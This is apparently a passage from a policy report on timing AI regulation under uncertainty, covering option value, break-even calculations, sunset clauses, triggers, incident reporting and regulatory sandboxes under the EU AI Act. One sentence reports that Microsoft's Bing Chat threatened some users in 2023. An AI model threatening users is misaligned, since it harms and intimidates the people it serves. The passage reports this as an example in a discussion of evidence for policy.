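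Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in a 1994 book. A firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back if prices fall, so it may do better to wait even when it expects a profit. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise points out that delay gains nothing if no further information is coming.

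For an AI rule, the two theories can support opposite decisions. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so restricting the release keeps a choice open, like preserving the wetland. But a rule that makes thousands of companies rebuild their software is more like the factory. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) combines both effects in one model of a pollution policy. The policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton of pollution does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy now, because the benefits exceed the costs by $500 million, but it leaves out the option of waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage proves high.

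| Assumptions | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with 2% of the pollution clearing each year | Wait | $87 million |
| Only 1% clears each year, so the damage lasts longer | Act now | $162 million |
| Repeal after ten years recovers 90% of the policy's cost | Act now | $98 million |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton instead of $10 or $30 | Wait | $506 million |

The third row matters most for reversed rules. The possibility of repeal makes early action more attractive, provided that repeal recovers the money. In Pindyck's model, the balance shifts toward early action once society can recover about three quarters of the cost. Staff time spent on yearly reports ends when the rule does, so most of that cost is recoverable in this sense, but the cost of redesigning a product is not.

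In the last row, greater uncertainty favours waiting, though people usually argue the reverse about AI risk. A regulator that waits can skip the policy if the damage turns out to be zero and still adopt it if the damage is high. But the model assumes that everyone knows how much damage the pollution does during the ten-year wait, and that no disaster can happen before the decade is over. These assumptions suit a harm that accumulates steadily, but not a catastrophe that could happen in the first year.

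### A worked example

Suppose a regulator suspects that a new kind of AI system causes serious harm. The probability that it does is p = 0.2. If it does, leaving the system unregulated for one period causes h = 100 in damage. A rule costs companies c = 10 in each period and prevents the harm completely. After the first period, everyone learns whether the harm is real. If it is, the regulator keeps the rule, or adopts one if it waited. If it is not, a regulator that acted repeals the rule at a reversal cost of r.

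| Choice | Cost if the harm is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now, repeal costs 5 | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Act now, repeal costs 15 | 20 | 25 | 24 |
| Act now, keep the rule whatever happens | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 110 | 0 | 22 |

In symbols, acting costs c + pc + (1 − p)r and waiting costs ph + pc. The term pc appears in both, because a harm that proves real needs the rule in the second period either way. Acting is therefore cheaper when c + (1 − p)r is less than ph, which rearranges to:

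p > (c + r) / (h + r)

If the cost of repeal, r, is 5, the break-even probability is 15/105, or about 0.14. If r is 15, it is 25/115, or about 0.22. With the same estimate of 0.2, the regulator should act now in the first case and wait in the second.

The figure of 24 for acting assumes that somebody else, such as a new president or a court, forces the repeal. With only one period left, keeping a useless rule costs 10 and repealing it costs 15, so a regulator with a free choice would keep it. Acting would then cost 20, which is less than waiting. Adding a third period makes waiting cheaper even if the regulator has a free choice. Keeping the useless rule would then cost 20, so the regulator would repeal it, and the totals would be 26 for acting and 24 for waiting.

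The size of the harm matters at least as much as the cost of repeal. If the harm, h, is 50 instead of 100, the break-even probability with a low repeal cost rises from 0.14 to 0.27, a larger increase than tripling the repeal cost produced. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests that had a similar result. Option value justified preserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right.

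The example assumes that a regulator can learn the truth in one period, but the best choice also depends on how long learning takes. In a climate-policy exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. AI harms also differ in how quickly regulators can learn about them. The Commerce Department could have learned a great deal about Fable's jailbreak by waiting a few hours, whereas evidence on biased hiring software takes years to gather, and applicants miss out on jobs in the meantime.

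### Rules that stop the regulator from learning

A regulator that bans a hiring tool may never discover whether the tool discriminates. In the worked example, a rule that prevents such learning stays in force and costs 20 over two periods. This is still less than waiting would cost, but the regulator gives up the 4 it would have saved by learning the truth and repealing the rule at low cost. Over three periods the same rule costs 30, against 24 for waiting, and the gap widens with each additional period.

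*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this problem. Suppose an AI system brings benefits of 10 a period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 30. If the regulator cannot learn more about the harm, it should allow the system only if the chance of harm is below one in three. If a period of full use would reveal whether the system is harmful, and the regulator could then withdraw it, the threshold rises to one in two, ignoring discounting. At exactly one in two, the regulator accepts an expected loss of 5 in the first period to learn whether the system is harmful, and expects to gain 5 in the second.

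This argument for faster adoption depends on two assumptions. The first is that people can stop using the system. When they can't, an optimistic regulator in Gans's model becomes more cautious, though a pessimistic one might still permit a little use to learn from it. The second is that only real use reveals the harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume instead that society learns about the risks as time passes, and they find that adoption should be gradual. If social damages are large and rise with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly.

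How much a regulator can learn before a model's release depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can reveal whether a model helps people make weapons. Bias in hiring depends on who applies and how recruiters use the scores, so a test before release will miss some of it. Gans makes a similar point about education, where a study might find that chatbots demotivate students but miss the new ways of learning that develop later. Laboratory tests can also be unsafe, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

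A limited trial is a middle option between a ban and unrestricted use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this idea to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A pilot costs something but produces knowledge that the company would not get by waiting. The regulatory equivalent is a sandbox or a release to vetted partners. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that postponing a decision creates an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision at the end. A government that says it will wait for evidence about AI may meet none of these conditions. Because of the Collingridge dilemma, it may no longer have the votes to act by the time the evidence arrives.

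### When nobody agrees on the probability

Under deep uncertainty, the regulator has no agreed value for p, the probability of harm. The break-even formula still helps because the regulator only has to judge whether p is above a threshold. The table gives this threshold, the lowest probability at which acting costs less than waiting, for three sizes of harm.

| Harm if unregulated | Repeal costs 5 | Repeal costs 15 |
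|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 38% |
| 100 | 14% | 22% |
| 500 | 3% | 5% |

If one expert puts the probability of harm at 10% and another at 60%, both estimates favour acting when the harm would be 500, so the experts don't need to agree. When the harm would be 100, the decision depends on which estimate the regulator uses. Nothing in the table would persuade someone who thinks the harm is impossible.

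Minimax regret is a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities. A choice's regret is the difference between what it costs and what the best choice would have cost, given what turns out to be true. The regulator picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the worked example, if the harm is real, waiting costs 110 and acting costs 20, so waiting brings a regret of 90. If the harm is not real, waiting costs nothing, so acting brings a regret of 15 or 25, depending on the cost of repeal. Both are below 90, so under this rule the regulator should act at either repeal cost, although on expected cost it should wait when repeal costs 15.

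Many people will find that result too cautious, because the method gives a harm with a one-in-a-million chance the same weight as one with a one-in-five chance. The method is also easy to manipulate, because whoever writes the list of scenarios has a good deal of control over the answer. If an opponent of the rule adds a scenario in which the rule keeps a medical tool worth 300 off the market, the possible regret from acting now rises above 300 and the advice changes to waiting.

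Robust decision making tries to deal with this by testing choices against many scenarios and showing people where each one fails. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it, building on the idea of deep uncertainty. Lempert had earlier worked on a two-period model of greenhouse gas policy with James Hammitt and Michael Schlesinger, which, as Pindyck notes, found that waiting for more information can sometimes be desirable. Robust decision making goes roughly as follows:

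1. Analysts collect candidate policies, and ask people who disagree for their assumptions and goals.
2. They calculate how each policy performs under a large number of combinations of those assumptions.
3. They look for the conditions under which a promising policy does badly.
4. They redesign the policy to cope with those conditions, test it again and show decision makers the remaining trade-offs.

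Combining probabilities of 5%, 20% and 50% with the three sizes of harm in the table and both repeal costs gives 18 combinations for the worked example, though a real study may use thousands. Acting costs less than waiting in 11 of them. It costs more only when the harm is 50 or 100 and the probability is 5% or 20%. At worst, acting costs about 22 more than waiting, while waiting can cost about 238 more than acting. A regulator that wants to avoid big mistakes would lean towards acting, but it would also know what a sceptic has to believe for the rule to be a waste.

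The method is most useful in its fourth step, the redesign. Suppose officials consider a lighter rule that only requires companies to report problems. It costs 2 in the first period and 1 to repeal, and the reports let officials stop half the harm. If the harm proves real, they adopt the full rule in the second period. With a harm of 100 and a probability of 20%, the expected cost is 14.8, lower than for any other option so far. The reporting rule has the lowest expected cost for probabilities from about 6% to 22% if repealing the full rule costs 5, and up to 34% if it costs 15. With a harm of 500, however, stopping only half of it is not enough, and the full rule with a low repeal cost has the lowest expected cost at any probability above about 5%.

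In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) think that the larger harms deserve more attention because AI systems are connected to one another and to infrastructure. A failure can spread, so the harm from delay may multiply while the burden of early action grows by a fixed amount. For example, a harm that starts at 1 and doubles every month reaches 64 after six months, by which time a rule with a burden of 10 a month has a total burden of 60. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone has complete information. They suggest that regulators should sometimes act on interim results from safety tests instead of waiting for the final ones.

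Kolt and colleagues' argument is strongest for agents with access to banks or power grids. It is much weaker for a tool that ranks job applicants, because bias in one employer's software does not spread to another's unless both use the same model. The costs of early action can also spread quickly, as when the shutdown of Fable reached users worldwide within an evening. Kolt and colleagues claim only that these costs are "often" linear, and they leave testing particular cases to later work.

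### What does a reversal cost?

The value of r used so far is invented. Nobody seems to have measured r for an AI rule, and the evidence from elsewhere is indirect.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites research by Bloom and others from 2007, which found that uncertainty can make companies' investment less responsive when they cannot easily undo it. Gans cites a 2022 study by Galasso and Luo, in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. But the companies may have feared the liability itself more than the uncertainty, and a fall in patents does not show how many useful implants patients lost. The closest evidence about AI is that exposed Italian companies' shares did not recover after ChatGPT returned, which may reflect doubts about what regulators would do next.

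How much compliance work is wasted depends heavily on when the rule is reversed. Careful companies had presumably done much of the work for the diffusion rule by the time the Commerce Department rescinded it, while few could have done much about India's permit requirement in the two weeks it lasted. Some of the work also stays useful after a rule is gone. An employer that listed all its hiring software for Colorado's 2024 act can use the list to write the notices that the 2026 act requires. Pindyck adds that companies that expect a repeal will probably put off some of their spending, which reduces the waste but also the protection people get while the rule is in force.

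A government that postpones one deadline loses credibility, which makes companies less likely to prepare for the next. Suppose a company can prepare for a new law early at a cost of 10, or at the last minute for 18. If it is sure the deadline will hold, it prepares early. If it thinks the chance is only 50%, waiting costs 9 on average, so it waits. It will prepare early only if it believes the deadline has at least a 56% chance of holding. When companies haven't prepared, that becomes an argument for postponing again. The EU runs this risk with its new deadline of 2 December 2027.

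The case for acting early is also weaker when companies doubt that a rule will last. In the worked example with cheap repeal, acting had an expected cost of 16, which was 6 less than waiting. If only half the companies comply in the first period because the rest expect a repeal, the rule costs half as much but also prevents only half as much harm. The expected cost of acting then rises to 21, only 1 less than waiting.

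An expected revision should do less damage than a surprise one, because companies can plan for it and avoid spending on things they may not need. Sunset clauses and triggers are meant to make revisions predictable.

### How much evidence should come before a law?

Researchers have argued about when to regulate most directly in a dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy, which began during the fight over SB 1047. Five days before Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They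 also proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a development is could still agree on what to do if it happens.

The newsletter Transformer reported that many of the people calling for evidence were critics of SB 1047 who doubted catastrophic risks. On that view, their demand was partly a polite way of saying that the bill had no evidence behind it.

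Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a technology can have a good record before it fails. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. If each launch had carried a 5% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 63% chance of nine safe flights in a row.

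Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they judged that the EU fully met nine of these goals, and that Britain and the United States each fully met one, by having a government AI safety institute.

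They also allege that conflicts of interest were hidden in the 2024 statement, because five of its 17 signatories, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that were not disclosed. Readers should have been told about the ties, but they don't make the argument wrong, and its central claim is close to what option value implies. A highly committal rule has a high c and a high r, so under the break-even formula a regulator needs a higher probability to adopt it.

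The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 statement also called for more transparency, a possible registry of capable models and reports of harmful events, though it was vague about what governments should require. Bommasani argues in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* that policy should itself generate evidence. In 2025 he helped write advice for Newsom that recommended disclosure and incident reports, both of which are on Casper and colleagues' list.

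The dispute that remains is about harm that only a committal rule could prevent. In *AI Snake Oil*, as quoted by Casper and colleagues, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimating the probability of such risks is not meaningful, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. They conclude that governments should not act on speculative figures. But a missing probability doesn't favor waiting over acting, since waiting is also risky, and a regulator can compare the two without a precise p, as in the 18 combinations. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger if acting would be very expensive or hard to reverse. Those are questions about c and r, which people can investigate now.

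Casper and colleagues take the cost of process rules too lightly. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is plausible for a handful of frontier developers that already do most of what is on the list. It is less plausible for Colorado's impact assessments, which were also process rules but would have applied to ordinary employers, landlords and lenders, at a cost nobody measured.

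Process rules also produce evidence only about the events their definitions cover. The lighter rule in the worked example was worth imposing because its reports let officials stop half the harm. California's reporting duty could not help in this way with the attack on Hugging Face because the attack did not meet its definition of an incident.

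## Which legal tools let a rule change without collapsing?

A rule is easier to change in an orderly way if the law specifies in advance who must reconsider it, what evidence they will have, and what happens if they do nothing. Lawmakers can use expiry dates, triggers, thresholds that officials can update, incident reports and regulatory sandboxes. These tools work best when the law also pays for or requires the collection of evidence. The most careful studies are of sandboxes, but they measure how much money start-ups raised, not whether the rules improved. The EU's AI Act combines nearly all of these tools, though most have not yet produced anything.

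### Expiry dates and planned adaptation

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause only requires someone to examine the rule, which stays in force even if the review never takes place. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that an expiry date lets a legislature decide again, using evidence from the law's first period. It also shifts the burden of finding a majority from opponents, who would need one to repeal a permanent law, to supporters, who need one to renew a temporary law. Gersen thought temporary laws were especially suitable for newly recognised risks.

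A temporary rule improves the second decision only if people learn something while the rule is in force. In February 2018, the US Drug Enforcement Administration used an emergency power to ban a class of chemicals related to the painkiller fentanyl for two years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. Before then, scientists complained that the ban put the chemicals in a legal category that made them hard to study, so the temporary rule held back some of the research that could have informed its renewal.

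In 1976, Colorado became the first American state with a general sunset law. Officials there review programmes against published criteria before legislators vote on renewing them. The state's 2026 AI act applies a modest version of this to its 60-day correction period, which expires after legislators have received two annual reports on enforcement.

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen call the more demanding approach "planned adaptation". They use the term for programmes that revise their rules when new knowledge appears and also take steps to produce that knowledge. They looked for examples in American health, safety and environmental regulation and found few.

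Air pollution is one of the better cases. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limits on fine particles. Companies attacked the studies behind the limits, partly because outsiders could not see the underlying health data. Congress paid for more research, and the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly, had independent scientists reanalyse the data. In 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings, and the EPA tightened the limits in 2006, 2012 and 2024. The reanalysis was worth funding because it could have contradicted the original findings. Colorado never arranged anything similar for the cost of its impact assessments.

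### Triggers, and how early to set them

A sunset clause depends on the calendar, while a trigger depends on events. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat set out a way of planning with triggers in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), which they developed for water management in the Netherlands:

1. Planners work out the conditions under which the present policy would stop meeting its goals. A dyke, for example, protects a town only up to a certain sea level.
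2. They list the policies that could follow and check which of these each early choice would rule out.
3. They choose measurements that would give warning, and the values at which someone must act.
4. They begin with the first policy, keep measuring, and switch when a measurement reaches its value.

London's flood defences work on a similar principle. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, planners track ten indicators, including sea level, and can bring decisions forward or put them off depending on the results. If the sea rises slowly, London can wait longer before paying for a new barrier, without abandoning the plan.

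The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before some measure of risk reaches 80. If the measure doubles every six months and the safeguard takes a year to prepare, the trigger must be 20. If officials set it at 60, the measure will pass 80 about two and a half months after reaching the trigger, with more than nine months of preparation left. AI capabilities have moved much faster than sea levels, so a trigger for AI may have to be set at a level that looks harmless.

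Triggers also fail when nobody outside government can tell whether the event has happened. The trigger the Commission first proposed for the EU's high-risk rules had this weakness because it depended on the Commission's own decision. Italy's seven conditions for ChatGPT's return were a better trigger because OpenAI could see most of what it had to do, although the Garante still judged the result.

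### Thresholds that officials can change

The EPA could tighten its particle limits because Congress had given it the power to set them. Congress has not substantially rewritten the Clean Air Act since 1990, so limits written into the statute might well have stayed the same.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. Lewis and colleagues list other parts of the Act that the Commission can revise this way, including the list of high-risk uses and the contents of technical documentation. However, EU law does not let legislators delegate the essential elements of a law, and the start date of the high-risk rules was not among the parts the Commission could revise. Postponing it therefore took a new regulation.

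Only California's legislators can change SB 53's definitions, which makes the definitions slower to update but protects companies from officials suddenly expanding the law. Delegating updates to officials also moves decisions from a legislature, which journalists watch, to an office that few people outside the industry follow. Requiring the office to publish its evidence for each change, and its reasons for refusing one, would reduce that problem.

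### Learning from things that go wrong

Incident reports can reveal harms that no one thought to test for. One of the longest-running reporting systems is in American aviation, where pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, so NASA, which cannot, runs the system and removes names before sharing what it learns. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

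The protection from penalties encourages people to report, but voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. This is also true of AI incidents. Suppose one company reports 40 incidents among 400 million users and another reports 10 among 10 million. The second company reports more incidents per million users (1 against 0.1), but it may just look harder for problems. Before comparing the companies, a regulator needs to know how much each one's AI is used and roughly how each one looks for problems.

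The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidance proposes a common template for these reports. Without one, an official in Brussels could not easily combine reports from 27 countries. There will probably be little to combine before December 2027, because the EU postponed both the duties for high-risk systems and the sections that define those systems.

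Definitions matter even more than templates, as California found after the attack on Hugging Face. Aviation's practice of collecting reports of near misses is a better model for loss of control, where the aim is to learn before anyone gets hurt.

### What Britain's financial sandbox achieved

A regulatory sandbox lets a regulator watch a product before it reaches the whole market. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025), the idea came from Sir Mark Walport, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox in 2016 for financial technology (fintech).

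A company applies with a new product and a plan for testing it. If the FCA accepts the company, it assigns a case officer and usually grants a restricted licence to serve a limited number of customers. After about six months, the company submits a final report and leaves, often applying for a full licence. The FCA has accepted more than 200 companies from over 630 applications, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox*.

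The FCA judged the first year of its sandbox a success. According to the law firm CMS Law-Now, the FCA reported that 90% of the companies that completed testing in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and that 40% of participants had found funding during or after their tests. These figures don't measure how much the sandbox helped, because the FCA had picked promising companies that might have found funding anyway. Economists have tried to separate the sandbox's effect from the effect of this selection.

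| | Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues | Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox companies | Drawn from the first five cohorts, which had 118 members | 46 for company size and 38 for fundraising, also from the first five cohorts |
| Comparison | Companies already in the sandbox with those that entered later, and with similar outsiders | Sandbox companies with similar outsiders, and with themselves before entry |
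| Participants against outsiders | About 15% more capital raised after entry | Larger, and more likely to raise money |
| Participants after entry against before | Funding rose, mostly in the first six months | No significant change |

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compares companies that entered in different batches, such as one that entered in June 2017 and one that was still waiting and would enter in July 2018. The FCA accepted both, so the difference between them is less likely to reflect its skill at picking good companies. The 15% gain was worth about $700,000. It was larger for small and young companies, and smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law and presumably needed less help from a case officer. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that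 participants were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found no such gain. Sandbox companies raised money in 19.6% of the quarters before they entered and 16.2% of those after. The researchers also found no gain when they compared earlier entrants with later ones, as Cornelli and colleagues had done. They suggest that the two studies' results may differ partly because their models treat traits such as a company's age differently. Their sample was also smaller, and a study of 38 companies could easily miss a moderate gain.

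The larger study gives better evidence on whether participants raised more money, but the gain it found came mostly within two quarters and had faded by the fourth. The study interprets this as a sign that investors treated admission as a mark of quality. If so, much of the benefit came from the FCA's approval, and companies that were turned away may have found it harder to raise money.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters after a company entered the sandbox, and more of them raised money after a year. They think competitors may copy a solution once a regulator has accepted it. That would benefit the public, though the effect was statistically significant in only some of the quarters they tested.

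Neither study examined whether the FCA wrote better rules. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, Allen (2025) reviewed ten years of experience and found that the evidence "tells us nothing" about the effect on regulation more broadly. Allen adds that volunteers are not representative of their industry, that close cooperation makes it easier for companies to capture the regulator, and that regulators face limits on sharing what they learn. An attempt to test products in several countries at once went badly. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and there has been no second round.

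Regulators may have learned something even where there is no evidence of it. The FCA recently brought together companies that plan to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, to test how its proposed requirements would work in practice. In *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026), the FCA says the results will inform its policy. Testing a draft rule is much closer to regulatory learning than testing one company's product. If the FCA publishes what it changed as a result, outsiders will be able to check whether the test informed its policy.

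### What AI sandboxes have produced so far

AI now features in 37% of applications to the FCA's innovation services, up from 31% in 2025. The FCA runs a separate "Supercharged Sandbox" for testing AI. Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving the second group of companies access to its Claude models. This gives small companies tools they might not be able to afford, but the regulator's view of what AI can do may come to depend on a few suppliers.

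Britain's medicines regulator finished the second phase of its AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in May 2026 after 13 months, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). Britain and Norway have also run sandboxes on AI and privacy law. The public evidence so far mostly covers activity, such as applications, cohorts and completed phases. It would be more useful to know which requirements regulators rewrote, dropped or kept because of a test.

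### How the EU's AI Act is supposed to learn

The AI Act makes learning a legal purpose of its sandboxes. Suppose a small company is developing software to rank job applicants. Evidence from its test could reach the law in these steps:

1. The company and a national authority agree on a plan for a limited period of testing. The authority explains how it reads the Act, and the company keeps its liability for any damage but avoids fines if it follows the plan and the guidance in good faith.
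2. At the end, an exit report records what they did and learned.
3. The authority sends the EU's AI Office and the AI Board an annual report. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) says these reports should cover good practice, incidents and lessons, with a view to revising the rules.
4. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, compares national experience and tries to keep interpretations consistent. Standards bodies can use the same evidence to revise technical standards.
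5. The Commission issues guidance, adopts a delegated act or proposes a new law.

Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox if they submit a plan and meet safeguards. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) explains that the Act exempts research before a product's release but not real-world testing, even if the product is called a "beta". The July 2026 amendments widened real-world testing and allowed the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox.

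Few companies may want to join an AI Act sandbox. Ahern points out that a sandbox cannot relax the rules, and that completing one does not earn the presumption of compliance that comes from following a harmonised standard. A company would have to reveal its plans to a regulator to get advice. Ahern also warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose the country whose authority reads the Act most leniently. In September 2026, the Commission proposed common principles for all kinds of sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees this non-binding proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below. Member states agreed on the principles in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

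The Act also schedules its own reviews. Under the text adopted in 2024, the Commission checks each year whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must report on the high-risk categories and on supervision by 2 August 2028, and on the whole Act a year later, then every four years. If these dates stay the same, the postponement means that the 2028 report will be due only eight months after the rules for hiring software begin to apply, and on the same day that the rules for regulated products take effect.

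### Who needs to tell whom?

In 2025, Lewis and colleagues mapped this system along three axes:

- the type of AI system, from banned systems to general-purpose models
- what the Act protects, such as health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment
- the kind of learning, which may take place within one person, within a company, between companies and enforcers, or among those who revise the rules

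Each combination is a setting in which someone might learn something. When a national authority examines hiring software for sex discrimination, for instance, the combination is a high-risk system, a fundamental right and learning through enforcement. Lewis and colleagues then listed more than 20 ways of revising the rules, from new standards to amendments of the Act, and marked which of 14 activities by companies and enforcers could inform each one. They marked nearly every pairing of activity and revision.

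In Ireland alone, ten agencies and departments supervise products under the laws connected to the Act, and nine other bodies protect fundamental rights. If each keeps records in its own format, nobody can search them together. Lewis and colleagues propose shared open-data formats so that each body can find and use the others' findings. They also note that people affected by AI decisions have few formal roles in the system beyond complaining, asking for an explanation and reporting wrongdoing under legal protection. A rejected applicant may know something the developer does not, but has no regular role in writing the tests.

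Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) argue that law alone cannot carry evidence upward and that the technical means for doing so remain underdeveloped. They examine a proposed tool called the Sandbox Configurator, which several of them helped design. Lawyers, engineers and regulators would write a test's legal requirements and goals in one machine-readable file, and each would see the results in a form suited to their work. The file would record every change, so a later reader could see how the parties agreed on what "sufficient robustness" means. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues concede that such tools mainly help the people inside one sandbox. Combining results from many sandboxes remains an unsolved design problem.

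Buscemi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers and an official of the AI Office, describe why this is hard. An engineer asked to "assess robustness" looks for a benchmark and a pass mark, while a lawyer looks for an obligation and the state of the art. Neither can easily check the other's answer. Many properties, including bias and accuracy, have plenty of measurements but no agreed pass marks. Their proposed cycle of mapping, assessing, reporting, learning and adapting gives both groups a common vocabulary, but they deliberately leave open how to turn a legal duty into a test. They also draw on financial sandboxes to recommend setting objectives beforehand and keeping negative results. A failed test can be more useful to the next regulator than a successful one, but a company has a strong incentive to leave it out of the exit report.

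### Captured, ignored or never reviewed

Every scheduled revision gives lobbyists another chance to weaken a rule. If an industry has a 20% chance of succeeding at each review, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five reviews. Standards committees carry a similar risk, because large multinationals can pay experts to attend for years, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to take part for that long. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues warn that these committees may choose technical options that are feasible and sell well over ones that better protect rights.

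Fixed rules can be weakened too, as the late cuts to SB 53 showed, and reviews can also strengthen a rule. The EPA's particle limits became stricter over time despite strong opposition. Independently checked evidence and a law requiring the agency to protect health seem to have helped. An adaptive AI rule needs both, because a review with no stated goal encourages people to renegotiate the entire rule.

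Companies may also ignore a rule that they expect to disappear. This is a serious problem for duties that require expensive redesign, but a smaller one for labels or reports, which cost little and are due immediately. Lawmakers can help by keeping violations punishable after the rule expires. They may have to state this in the rule itself. In India, for example, the general law that preserves liability after a repeal does not cover a temporary law that expires.

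Reviews often come late or not at all. The Clean Air Act requires one every five years, but the EPA took about ten to finish the review that led to the 1997 limits, and did so only after the American Lung Association had taken it to court. The European Commission has missed an AI Act deadline for its guidelines on high-risk systems. A right to sue helps, as does a default that determines whether the rule ends or continues if the review is missed. Opponents of the rule gain from delay if the default is to end it, while supporters gain if the default is to continue it. It makes sense to end the rule if keeping a needless burden would be a worse mistake than allowing the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and to continue it otherwise.

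### An illustration: India's permit requirement redesigned

The following redesign is invented for illustration. It assumes that MeitY's most urgent and testable worry in March 2024 was that chatbots might mislead voters. Voting was to run from 19 April to 1 June, with results on 4 June.

| Feature | Advisory of 1 March 2024 | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Advisory | Temporary rules under section 87 of the Information Technology Act |
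| Scope | All intermediaries or platforms | Chatbot services with at least five million registered users in India |
| Key term | "Unreliable", undefined | "Voting error": an answer that contradicts the Election Commission's published information on dates, eligibility, registration or polling places |
| Main duty | Permission before offering a model | A warning label, and the results of a standard test within 14 days |
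| Consultation | None before issue | Draft on 1 March, with comments until 10 March |
| Trigger | None | At an error rate of 10% or more, the service must send voting questions to the Election Commission's website until it passes a new test |
| Expiry | None | 13 June, 90 days after the final text of 15 March |
| Review | None | Published by 29 May, with error rates, costs, complaints and reasons for renewing the rule or letting it end |

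The final text would have appeared on the same day as the real replacement, so the two-week consultation would have added no delay. Companies would have delivered their first results by 29 March, three weeks before voting began. If MeitY had then let the rule expire, the companies would have wasted little, since a label and a test cost little compared with rebuilding a product or keeping it off the market.

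The test would need enough questions to make false alarms unlikely. A chatbot whose true error rate is 8% should not set off the trigger, but it would have about an 18% chance of doing so on a test of 200 questions, and about a 1% chance on a test of 1,000. The questions would also have to cover several Indian languages, because a model that answers well in English may do worse in Tamil or Marathi.

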